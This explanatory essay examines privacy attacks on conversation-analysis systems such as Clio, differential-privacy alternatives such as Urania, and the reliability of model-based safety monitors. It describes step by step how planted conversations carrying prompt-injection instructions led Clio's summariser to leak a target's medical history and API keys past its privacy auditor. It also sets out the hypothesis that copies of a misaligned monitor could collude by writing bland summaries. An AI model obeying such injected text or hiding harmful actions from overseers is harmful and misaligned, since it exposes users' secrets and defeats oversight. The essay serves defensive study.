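The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They tested 100 invented medical chats, running Clio on each one together with 1,000 chats from WildChat. Each invented chat was based on a synthetic patient record with one of 47 diseases in the patient's history. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to find out the disease. The attacker also knew the list of diseases, the models Clio used and the minimum cluster size.

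The attack exploits the aggregation threshold, which is meant to protect a user's privacy but works only if the other conversations in the cluster come from different people. In these tests, Clio described a cluster only if it contained at least 50 conversations, so the attacker planted 49 that resembled what the target had probably written. Clio then described the cluster if the target's conversation joined it and discarded it otherwise.

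The planted conversations also contained instructions for Clio's models. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, a model follows instructions in text that it should only analyse. The extractor copied the instructions into its summaries of the planted chats. The model that describes clusters then read those summaries alongside the target's, followed the instructions and put the target's medical history in the description. The attacker then only had to search the published descriptions for the target's age, gender and symptom.

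An attack can work even if the target's name is removed, because the attacker already knows it. An investor who knows that Bramwick is testing a colitis drug could plant requests to rewrite press releases about colitis trials. If the resulting description mentioned a failed trial, the investor would learn something valuable even though Clio had removed every proper noun.

### How often it worked

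The researchers configured Clio with four families of models. The table gives results for 100 targets in each family. "Search" means the attacker looked for matching words in the descriptions, and "model" means Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the descriptions for the attacker. In both cases the attacker guessed if the descriptions did not help. The last two columns show the results when the attacker used the search but could decline to answer.

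| Models running Clio | Correct by guessing alone | Correct with search | Correct with model | Targets answered when abstaining was allowed | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22% | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 22% | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 22% | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 22% | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The attack achieved the paper's headline result with Qwen, recovering the medical history from up to 65% of chats with nearly 100% precision. Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude, and with Claude models the attacker could answer for only 17 of the 100 patients. All 17 answers were correct, whereas guessing would have got about four right. This is more worrying than the rise from 22% to 34%, because an attacker who knows which answers to trust can act on them.

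The guessing baseline depends on what information the model is given. Annamalai and colleagues obtained the 22% by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the patient's details and the list of diseases. When they also gave it one worked example for each disease, it guessed 36% correctly. The search attack improved too, but with Claude models its lead over guessing shrank from 12 percentage points to 8. The paper's text describes Qwen's 71% as twice the baseline, which fits the 36% baseline but is more than three times the 22% one.

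The invented chats also made the attack easier. The researchers' instructions required each chat to include the patient's age, gender, race, symptoms and medical history, usually in a sentence or two. They point out that some real WildChat users write in much the same way, but many people would spread these details over a long conversation or leave some out.

It is debatable whether Clio's extractor did anything wrong. Its instructions say to omit personal details, but the examples listed, which end with "and so on", don't include age or illness. With Claude models, 49% of the summaries of the target chats still contained the disease and 22% contained the age. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic promises much broader privacy than this list covers.

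They also tried the attack on information that the instructions more clearly cover. They wrote 100 chats in which a user asked for an app and supplied a company name and an API key, a secret code that gives software access to a service. An attacker who knew the type of app and the company recovered 56 of the keys. The chats included an instruction to the assistant to keep the key exactly as written, which may have made the extractor more likely to copy it. Even so, the 56 were real leaks, because a random string of 24 letters and digits is impossible to guess.

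### Why the cluster audit missed it

Clio's last layer should have removed descriptions like these. To test it, the researchers gave the attacker five symptoms instead of one and collected the 163 descriptions, across all four families, from which the attacker had extracted the disease. The auditing model rated none of them as unacceptable and gave 57.7% the best score, 5 out of 5. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor made no difference.

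The auditor explained that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and gender were common information, and that the symptoms were generic. These points are reasonable, but the audit fails because it covers only the descriptions, which the attacker combines with what they already know. This is also a reason to doubt Anthropic's earlier finding that the final clusters contained no private information, since a similar model made that judgement.

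A human reviewer might be more suspicious of a cluster in which 50 people all ask about the same 47-year-old. The researchers therefore made a second version of the attack, in which the description looked like an ordinary request that happened to mention the disease. With Claude models, only about 15% of these descriptions contained the patient's age, gender or symptoms, and the attacker could give an answer for 25% of the targets, compared with 26% in the first version. The researchers searched the descriptions for personal details but did not show the descriptions to Anthropic's reviewers.

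### What happens with more conversations

Anthropic runs Clio on far more than 1,000 conversations. A larger dataset contains more genuine chats similar to the target's, so the target's chat is less likely to be grouped with the ones the attacker planted. Annamalai and colleagues tested this with Claude models and an attacker who knew five of the target's symptoms. The attacker could give an answer for 26% of targets with 1,000 chats, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000.

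The 2% figure means two patients out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Both answers were correct, but two cases are too few to show that the attack is always right at this size. The 2% figure is also for an attacker who knows five of the target's symptoms, such as a relative or a close colleague. The paper does not give a figure for an attacker who knows one symptom and faces 100,000 chats.

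Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few exposed users amount to a serious privacy breach. They are right that privacy shouldn't be judged by an average, because a person whose illness leaks gains nothing from other users' safety. But the attack targets one chosen person at a time, so a 2% success rate means that an attacker would usually learn nothing about their target, not that 2% of users have had their secrets published.

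The researchers think that similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are also vulnerable, though they haven't attacked them. OpenAI's fixed labels would stop a model from writing a disease into a description. An attacker could still try to get round a minimum of 100 users by supplying 99 of them, then subtracting their known answers from the total. For Bramwick, this would reveal at most that someone had asked for help editing a text. Fixed labels are therefore still safer than free text, at least for secrets that no label describes.

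### What the Imperial audit tested

Before releasing the results of its pilot with outside researchers in August 2026, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available, to try to identify users. According to Anthropic, the lab could not identify anyone or find any other violation of the company's threat model.

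The threat model counts four outcomes as harms. An attacker might link a named person to something they discussed with Claude, infer a sensitive fact about them, learn something about a small recognisable group, or connect an organisation with something it has not made public. Bramwick's failed trial would be an example of the last harm, and Anthropic's own example is a company's unannounced product plans. An attack can succeed without identifying an individual. Anthropic would be much more concerned if an attacker narrowed a cluster about ending a relationship to 20 real people than if they did the same for a cluster about swimming.

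Anthropic assumes that a determined and competent outsider has the published data, knows the method in full, can find anything a member of the public could, and can use the most capable AI models. It does not treat every recoverable detail as a harm. For example, if 70 out of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 showed medium, a reader can work out that the last one showed high frustration, even if Anthropic left that category out. Anthropic would object only if this helped to expose someone.

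The lab did find that when many unrelated people use the same software tool, the tool's distinctive wording can end up in the description of their cluster. The testers used this to link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. Anthropic does not consider this a violation because the link identified no person or organisation. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, change how Clio writes descriptions and run the lab's method on future releases itself.

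This result is compatible with CLIOPATRA's. In CLIOPATRA, Annamalai and colleagues chose their targets and planted conversations before Clio ran. The Imperial team looked for exposed users in finished data that, as far as anyone knows, contained no planted conversations. Because its audit began after publication, it could not show what would have happened if someone had interfered earlier.

### Is planting conversations practical?

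Anthropic considered this possibility and dismissed it as "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the sampling dates only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were studying. The planted conversations would have to be selected by random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, form a tight enough cluster to meet the minimums, and pass automated and human review.

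Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot weakens this argument. Outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and they could gain from the published clusters. Anthropic's risk assessment considers what a malicious researcher could do through the study's questions, which its staff review, but not someone who knows the design and also plants conversations. For example, someone who knew that METR was comparing use before and after a model release could have guessed roughly when to plant them.

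The researchers also point out that organised groups already send Claude enormous numbers of messages. The almost 300,000 requests that Moonshot AI forwarded to Claude support this claim.

The attacker must plant enough conversations, but the target's conversation must also be in the sample. Suppose people have 250 million conversations with Claude during a study, and Anthropic samples 250,000 of them. The target's conversation then has a one in 1,000 chance of being selected, and the attacker can't raise that chance by planting conversations. Even if the target discussed the illness in 20 separate conversations, the chance that at least one would be selected is only about 2%.

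The attacker would also have to plant about 49,000 conversations for 49 to reach the sample. The number sampled would typically vary by about seven either way, so the attacker couldn't count on being exactly one short of the threshold. Planting more would help the cluster meet the threshold, but Clio describes a cluster from a sample of its summaries, which might not include the target's. In the researchers' tests with 100,000 chats and Claude models, 1,000 planted conversations shared a cluster with 9% of the targets. A description based on 50 of those 1,001 summaries would draw on the target's about 5% of the time, so the attack could work on fewer than one target in 200, even if every target's conversation was among those Clio analyzed.

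Anthropic therefore has the better argument about its past releases. A stranger seeking a particular person's medical history would have had very little chance of getting it from the pilot data. But this protection comes mainly from sampling, and much less from the layers that Anthropic says remove private information. If the company sampled a larger share of its traffic, or studied a small population such as the users of a new product, the target would be much more likely to be included and the attack would become more realistic.

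When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described measures it was exploring, including better filtering of sensitive content and limits on access to Clio. The researchers doubt that these will be enough, because they still depend on a model to identify what is private, and they prefer a mathematical guarantee. Peter Kairouz, one of the three researchers, also helped develop the system they recommend, so he has an interest in it, though that doesn't invalidate the attack.

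### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy can protect published statistics as well as training data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A randomised method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs E,

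Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

If ε is small, the method is almost as likely to publish a given result without the conversation as with it, so the result reveals little about whether the conversation was in the dataset. δ is a small allowance for this guarantee to fail. The definition covers every possible dataset, including one in which an attacker planted all the other conversations.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a dataset contains a conversation about Bramwick's trial. If δ is zero, a published result can multiply these odds by at most e^ε, regardless of the investor's skill or other knowledge. At ε = 1, that factor is about 2.72. The odds then rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%, so the investor learns very little.

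Now suppose the employee had five conversations about the trial, the guarantee protects each one separately, and the investor wants to know whether the dataset contains all five or none. The limit becomes e⁵, or about 148, so the odds can rise to 148 to 99. A 1% suspicion could become a 60% belief, even though the developer could truthfully advertise the same ε = 1.

The limit is also looser if the investor already knows that a single conversation is in the data and wants to learn what it contains. Replacing a conversation about a successful trial with one about a failed trial means removing one record and adding another, so the factor is e² instead of e. The investor's estimate of the chance that the trial failed could then rise from 1% to about 7%.

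### How Urania works

Clio's free text was the obstacle to using differential privacy. Liu and colleagues at Google avoided this problem with Urania, a system that chooses keywords from the conversations and passes only those keywords to the model that writes the text.

It begins like Clio, by summarising each conversation and turning the summary into an embedding. It then groups the embeddings with a version of k-means that adds random noise, so that the centre of each group does not depend much on any one conversation. Finally, it assigns each conversation to the group with the nearest centre.

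Urania also adds noise to the number of conversations in each group before comparing it with the minimum size. An attacker who plants exactly one conversation fewer than the minimum can then no longer tell whether the group appeared because of the target's conversation or because of the noise. Occasionally an empty group passes the minimum, and Urania gives it random keywords.

For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the conversations one at a time and assigns each up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each keyword occurs and adds noise to the counts. With ε set to 1 for this step, the noise typically changes a count by about seven. If 80 conversations in Bramwick's group received the keyword "press release" and only one received "colitis", "press release" would almost certainly remain among the most common keywords, while "colitis" would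 be hard to distinguish from a keyword that no conversation had received.

Finally, another model writes a description from the group's most common keywords. The description can't reveal that Bramwick's trial failed unless the keywords already do. An attacker can still put instructions in a planted conversation, but those instructions can affect at most the five keywords chosen for that conversation, and the model chooses the target's keywords separately.

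The main theorem is that Urania satisfies (ε_c + ε_hist + ε_size, δ_c)-differential privacy, where the three ε values are for the clustering, the keyword counts and the group sizes, and δ_c is the clustering's small allowance for failure. The ε values add up because each of these steps uses the conversations and could reveal a little about them. The ε for keyword counts does not grow with the number of groups, since each conversation belongs to only one group. Writing the description adds nothing to the total because it uses only results that are already protected. If the developer derives the list of keywords from the same conversations, that step has its own ε.

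### What the protection costs

Liu and colleagues used a public collection of chats to compare Urania's descriptions with those of a simplified version of Clio. They measured the share of topics in the simplified Clio's results that also appeared in Urania's. In the table, the total ε includes 1 for choosing keywords. The last column shows the result of the earlier calculation for a 1% suspicion about one conversation, ignoring δ.

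| Liu and colleagues' name for the setting | Total ε | Share of topics found | Highest belief a 1% suspicion could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 91% | 100% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% | Over 99.9% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% | Over 99.9% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% | 97% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% | 60% |

The setting labelled high privacy lost more than 90% of the topics and still allowed someone's confidence in a suspicion to rise from 1% to 60%. The number of descriptions fell from about 3,700 at the lowest level of privacy to about 300 at the highest, mostly because the noisy clustering placed its centres badly. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically leaves out some kinds of conversation. That would be a serious flaw in a tool meant to find unexpected uses, which often begin with a few people.

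The descriptions that remained were no worse than the ordinary ones. A model comparing the two picked Urania's between 62% and 70% of the time. But both did poorly when the model scored them separately, averaging less than 1.4 out of 5.

The limits in the table are worst cases, and the noise can protect users in practice even when the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a simplified Urania whose keywords included every disease on the attacker's list. At ε = 25, where the formal limit is useless, the attacker's precision with Claude models fell from 100% to 48%, because Urania sometimes published a disease that no one in the group had. At ε = 50, precision was 65% with Claude models and back to 100% with Qwen models.

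### Google's use of Urania on image prompts

In November 2026, Google reported a much larger study with a much smaller ε. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to analyse 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people had created or edited images. The researchers did not look at any images or individual prompts. They report a total ε of at most 0.04, with δ = 0, so a 1% suspicion about one conversation can rise only to about 1.04%.

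The results were still informative. Urania produced about 800 clusters, with titles such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores" and "Refining Room and Floor Plan Layouts". Almost 80% of the conversations in the social and viral clusters involved pictures of people, and Rembrandt was the artist users mentioned most often.

The larger dataset probably explains much of the difference from the earlier tests. The same amount of noise matters less in a cluster of thousands of conversations than in one of 150. Random sampling also helps, because an outsider cannot be sure that a particular conversation was included. If a method has ε = 1 and each conversation has a 1% chance of selection, the overall ε is ln(1 + 0.01(e − 1)), or about 0.017. Sampling also helps protect people whose conversations Clio might analyze, but if Clio selects a target's conversation, there is no formal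 limit on what its results might reveal about that conversation.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues still lost some useful information. They wanted to compare the language of prompts across categories, such as how many adjectives people used, but the noise made precise comparisons impossible. They also excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, so the study would have missed the rarest uses.

They overstate the guarantee when they say it makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data, even after prompt injection. Differential privacy makes a revealing result almost as likely without the person's conversation as with it, and ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ. With ε at 0.04, the claim is nearly true for someone with one conversation. But Google protects each conversation separately, and its data covered 90 days. For someone who edited a photo every day, the total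 ε could reach 90 × 0.04 = 3.6, and a 1% suspicion that the dataset included them could rise to 27%. Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users, not just single conversations, as an open problem.

Even perfect protection of this kind would apply only to what the developer publishes. Urania's software reads the original prompts, and Google can still hold the prompts and images after the study ends. Liu and colleagues say that their method does not address the risks of collecting the data in one place. In Bramwick's case, ε would limit what the investor could learn from a report, but it would not stop an employee with access to the log store from opening the press release. The protection also does not apply to safety runs that link results to accounts.

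### A test that could settle the dispute

Neither Anthropic nor its critics have publicly tested an attack on the live Clio system they disagree about. Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement by letting an outside team attempt one. It could create several hundred test accounts, use each to discuss an invented illness or business secret with Claude, and give the team the sort of facts about each account's user that an acquaintance might know. The team would then plant conversations from its own accounts while Clio ran with its usual sampling, thresholds and reviews. The staff who review clusters should not know which study was the test.

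The team should also guess at secrets that no one had ever typed into Claude, to show how often its guesses would be right without any leak. Three hundred targets would be enough for a useful test, because if the true success rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes would be only 5%.

Anthropic should run the test twice, once with ordinary sampling and once with every target's conversation included. If the attack failed both times, Annamalai and colleagues would have to accept that Clio's other layers work better in the live system than in their copy. If it succeeded only when the targets were included, users' privacy would depend on Anthropic sampling a small share of the traffic, and the company could publish a maximum share and keep to it. If it succeeded under ordinary sampling, Anthropic would have little reason to prefer Clio to a system like Urania for anything it publishes.

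## How much do the models inside the pipelines see, and how well do they judge?

Clio and Urania protect published results in different ways, but both begin by having a language model read the conversations. The analyst then works from the model's output, usually without a transcript that would show whether the model missed a threat or mistook a joke for one.

### What each model call receives

A call is a single request to a model. It starts with an empty context window and ends when the model answers, so calls share weights but not text. The table lists the main calls in the 2024 version of Clio, based on the prompts and settings that Tamkin and colleagues published.

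| Model call | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Screener (optional) | One conversation and a yes-or-no question | Yes or no |
| Extractor | One conversation and one question | Up to two sentences, a category or a score |
| Embedding model | One summary | 768 numbers |
| Cluster summariser | 50 summaries from one cluster and 50 from just outside it | A name and a two-sentence description |
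| Category proposer | Names and descriptions of about 40 clusters, and of some nearby ones | Names for broader categories |
| Category merger | The category names proposed for every neighbourhood | A shorter list of names |
| Category assigner | One cluster's name and description, and the list of categories | The best category for that cluster |
| Auditor | One cluster's name and description | A privacy score from 1 to 5, with a reason |

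Only the screener and the extractor receive what users wrote, one conversation per call. The call that processes Bramwick's press release doesn't include the colleague's CV or the supplier's cancelled order. The category merger covers the whole dataset, but it receives only a list of category names, such as "Write and edit business communications".

One reason for this is that context windows are limited. Tamkin and colleagues divided the clusters into neighbourhoods because the names and descriptions of all of them might not fit in Claude's context window. Another reason is that most of these tasks don't require the model to see more. A model can summarise a chat about a broken dishwasher without knowing about anyone else's chats. Separate calls can also run at the same time.

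The text also shrinks quickly. In Tamkin and colleagues' cost estimate for 100,000 conversations, the extractor reads 130 million tokens and writes 10 million, and the labels for all 1,000 clusters total 50,000. A model could read all the labels in a single call and get an outline of what the conversations were about, without seeing the text of any of them.

The results are combined outside the language models, so if anyone has a unified view of the conversations, it is a person who can query the database. K-means compares all the embeddings at once, but it only sorts numbers into groups. The database records each conversation's cluster, along with details such as language and length. The analyst's screen shows these together, for example on a map of the clusters coloured by safety score. Authorised staff can also open example conversations from a cluster through a feature called "traces".

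### When one call covers many of a user's sessions

Anthropic has also built a monitoring system that gives one model call a much wider view of a single person. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company watches for misuse of the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and the difference may only become clear over many requests.

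The first call summarizes one interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened. A second call reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites interactions so a reviewer can check them. A model also assigns a level of harm, which helps staff decide which reports to look at.

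The instructions describe known harms but also require the model to flag other obvious ones. For example, the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions did not specifically cover.

If Anthropic used this method on the Bramwick employee's chats, the report could connect those chats much as a memory feature could. It would also leave out the colleague and the supplier, unless staff grouped the summaries by company instead of by user. Anthropic restricts access to such summaries as tightly as it restricts access to the original text.

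Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the originals. They rated 96% as accurate enough to judge harm and 98% as complete enough, although both figures include summaries with minor flaws. Sumers and colleagues call the second-stage reports highly reliable but give no figure. A figure would matter more here because these reports draw broader conclusions and the model that writes them does not read the originals. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), an independent study, found that hierarchical summarisation improved monitoring, especially with stronger models, but that computer use remained harder to monitor than chat.

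### What changes when an agent asks the questions

A human analyst browses the cluster titles, picks one that looks odd and runs Clio again with a narrower question. An AI agent with the same permissions could do this too, and for much longer. Extraction makes up $45 of the estimated cost of a run over 100,000 conversations, so asking 200 new questions would cost about $9,000 at 2024 prices.

The agent would not need to hold all the conversations in its context window, because it could keep notes, discard what it no longer needed and send another query when a new idea came up. So once one system can decide what all the other calls will look for, it is no longer reassuring that no single call holds all the conversations.

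The agent's permissions would determine what it could learn. In a research run, it would receive only clusters above the minimum size, but a long series of questions could weaken that protection. If one query returned 60 conversations about failed drug trials and a second query, which excluded bowel disease, returned 59, the agent could infer that one conversation concerned a failed trial for a bowel disease. Anthropic considers combining studies an ineffective way to identify people, because each study uses its own random sample and time period. It says it would revisit this view if it ran several studies on one sample, and an agent asking follow-up questions would be doing that.

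In a safety run, an agent with access to the account links could collect every summary from accounts with a Bramwick email address and read them in one context window. A human investigator with the same access could do the same, but would need a reason to spend the time on Bramwick, while an agent could repeat the search for thousands of companies.

However, the agent would inherit the extractor's mistakes. It could not tell that a summary had left something out unless it could open the transcripts.

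### How well Clio recovers topics

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether Clio could recover known topics. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics and then 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without being given the categories. The researchers then supplied the 20 categories, and Clio assigned each cluster to one of them. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

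This is good evidence that Clio can distinguish a question about investments from one about theology. But the test was easier than real use because Claude both wrote and read the conversations, and wrote each one to fit a single topic. Real users misspell things, use slang and change the subject. Clio was also given the correct list of categories for the last step. When it generated its own, it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered troubleshooting technology.

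Accuracy fell from 94% to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about subjects such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of this to Claude's reluctance to discuss such subjects, which also made the invented conversations less realistic. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. These explanations are plausible, but a safety team relies on Clio most for this kind of subject.

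Staff also checked Clio's summaries of real conversations by hand, and judged them accurate for 93 of 100 random conversations and 98 of 100 that safety tools had flagged. The most common error was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation on several topics. In those cases, Claude tended to keep the most harmful request. This helps with finding abuse, but if a user spends an hour on homework and two minutes on something alarming, the summary may mainly describe the alarming part.

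### False alarms and missed violations

To test its safety classifiers, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 500,000 conversations from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (needing immediate review). Tamkin and colleagues then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so either measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

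These are cluster averages, which can hide disagreements about individual conversations. A cluster could have the same flag rate and concern score as another even if the classifier flagged different conversations from the ones Claude rated as concerning.

In the clusters where the two measures disagreed, the classifiers often flagged harmless requests to improve a résumé, possibly because résumés are full of personal details, which are also common when someone is tracking or targeting another person. They also flagged ordinary questions about programming and network security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, which describe weapons, damage and targets. The classifiers could therefore have flagged Bramwick's colleague for asking for help with a résumé and missed the press release about the failed trial.

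The classifiers also missed violations, and often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been harmless, and Claude may have refused others.

For this comparison, Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's concern scores as correct because they had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores on the same 200 conversations. That correlation is high, but safety tools had already picked out half of those conversations, which made the sample easier to rank than ordinary traffic. Rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores, so Claude could rate every conversation one point too high and still put them in the right order.

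More importantly, a comparison between two automated systems can only reveal mistakes that only one of them makes. If Claude and the classifiers both labeled a type of abuse harmless, that abuse would not have appeared as a disagreement.

### When the question demands an answer

A model can give a concern score of 1 when it finds nothing wrong, but many open-ended questions have no equivalent answer. In August 2026, Anthropic warned researchers that if a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even with almost no evidence. In its example, a researcher asks about users' attitudes to running, and Claude infers from a user's request for book recommendations that the user dislikes running.

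Asking what went wrong in each conversation has the same problem. Claude will find a fault even in a perfectly good answer and state it plainly. Clio then clusters these faults, and a reader who sees thousands of conversations under a heading about poor advice could easily think that Claude often gives it. Anthropic recommends always offering an option such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations.

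Clio also tends to exaggerate problems, so a cluster's name can sound worse than most of the conversations in it. This is partly because its instructions tell the model that clusters describing harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". That helps safety staff, who would rather look at a harmless cluster than miss a dangerous one. But Claude also exaggerates on its own. It may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", or call a correct answer overconfident because it contained no caveats.

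Anthropic's warning also limits what the 2024 accuracy figures can support. They apply to conversation topics, and the tests did not cover Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. This matters for the Oxford group's early finding, reported by Anthropic, that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. The finding may be true, but if Claude judged both its own warmth and the user's mood from the same transcript, a generally friendly tone could have raised both ratings.

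METR checked one such judgement against real outcomes by comparing Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks would take with times recorded in an earlier study of developers. The two correlated, which supports using the estimates to compare tasks but does not show that they are right on average. If every estimate were twice the real time, the correlation would be perfect, but the estimates would still greatly exaggerate how much time Claude saves.

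### What outside studies found

Other researchers have used models to label conversations and then compared the labels with human judgements. They often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels that agree and pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

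*How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) reports that a model did well at the simple task of sorting conversations into work, coursework and personal use, agreeing with human labels on 88% of 194 conversations. With chance agreement of about 33%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.82. The researchers removed ambiguous conversations from the test, so the model probably does somewhat worse on ordinary traffic.

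The same study used a model to label whether users were requesting information, wanting something done or expressing themselves. When the model chose "expressing", human readers agreed only 35% of the time. Many of these users had mentioned something personal while asking for help, and the model had treated this as the purpose of the conversation. A developer relying on that label would greatly overestimate how many people use the assistant just to talk about themselves.

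The errors can be much larger. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) compared automated and human labels on 248 student conversations from several datasets. In one dataset, the automated method classed 72% of conversations as related to an assignment, while human readers classed only 7% that way. A university relying only on the automated result might have rewritten its coursework rules to address a problem that was much rarer than it appeared.

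People sometimes disagree with each other too. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers independently judged whether the user's task had been completed in each of 300 WildChat conversations. They agreed on 62%, with a kappa of only 0.25. Many disagreements involved conversations with no task, such as a user typing "Hi" and the assistant offering help. A better model would not resolve these cases, because they have no clear answer until somebody decides what counts as a task.

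*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for safety monitoring. The researchers collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. A Gemini model checked 391,562 messages for 28 features, such as delusional thinking, reading each message together with the three before it. The model's agreement with a sample of 560 human annotations had a kappa of 0.566, close to the 0.613 for the researchers' agreement with each other on a similar measure.

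The model's flags were more reliable for suicidal thoughts than for violent ones. People confirmed 69 of its 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%), but only 82 of its 133 flags for violent thoughts (62%). The share of false flags would probably be higher in ordinary traffic, where such thoughts are rarer. These figures also don't measure how many dangerous messages the model missed, particularly threats that only made sense given something the user had written much earlier.

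These results suggest that models are good enough to sort conversations by subject and to choose which ones a person should read first. They are much less reliable as the only evidence of what a user felt or intended.

### Could a monitor share the blind spots of the model it watches?

Developers often monitor a model with the same model or a closely related one. Clio, for example, uses Claude to read Claude's conversations. If the assistant fails to recognise a new kind of scam, the monitor may miss it too and describe the exchange as ordinary business advice.

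Adding another model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous conversations. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous conversations get past both. If the second monitor misses half of the conversations that the first one missed, 5% do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives reason to expect some overlap. It measured how often two models chose the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Their errors were correlated, especially when the models were accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for their accuracy. If that continues, developers may come to rely on models for oversight just as the models become worse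 at catching each other's errors.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. In *How Do I ...?* (2026), a study of students' questions to chatbots, 11 models agreed with each other more than human raters did (kappa of 0.532 versus 0.472). The researchers caution that this doesn't make the models more correct, because the human disagreements may reflect real ambiguity in what students wrote.

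A model may also judge its own actions too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on tasks such as writing code and handling email. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct in the conversation where they had taken it than in a new one. In one test, this bias made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction.

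The bias also made it harder for models to tell good work from bad. When they rated code in a new conversation, they scored a working solution higher than a faulty one about 99% of the time, but this fell to 89% when they rated code in the same response that produced it. Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently help.

This result is less worrying for Clio than for an agent that has to decide whether its own last action was safe. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias appeared when the action being judged was part of the model's own earlier output in the conversation, but not when the model was only told that it had written something. Clio's extractor starts a new conversation and receives the transcript as material to analyse, which resembles the condition in which the models judged best.

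A more serious possibility is that a monitor shares the aims of the model it watches. Khullar and colleagues mention the hypothesis that copies of a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with its developer's, could protect each other by not reporting harmful actions. In a pipeline like Clio, the extractor could do this by writing a bland summary. Every later model works from that summary, so none could recover the missing details. The copies would not need to communicate, because the same weights could lead them all to make the same choice. But this is hypothetical, and all the errors described above can be explained without a hidden aim.

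Developers can respond by having people read a sample of the original conversations and by using a different model as a second monitor. This model should preferably come from another developer, since models from the same developer share more errors. A company could avoid sending users' chats to a competitor by running an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own servers. Reviewers could then focus on conversations that the two models described differently.

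Human review protects better against mistakes that all the models make, but only if people also read conversations the models labeled harmless. In the process Sumers and colleagues describe, a reviewer first reads the model's report on a user, then reads the cited interactions and a random sample only if the report suggests a violation. This catches false alarms well but would miss a harmful user whose report looked innocent.

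### Measuring how far developers depend on the reports

Staff could also use test accounts, like those in the proposed test of Clio's privacy, to stage realistic scams, threats and attempts to evade the rules, and count how many the monitoring system missed. With 400 cases and a detection rate of 90%, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. People should write the cases without help from the models being tested, and some cases should spread the harm over many sessions.

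Staff should also read a random sample of conversations that every model passed as harmless. If they read 1,000 and found no serious violation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in every million. Random reading can therefore reveal common violations that the models miss, but it can't be relied on to find rare ones, so the developer would also need the planted cases.

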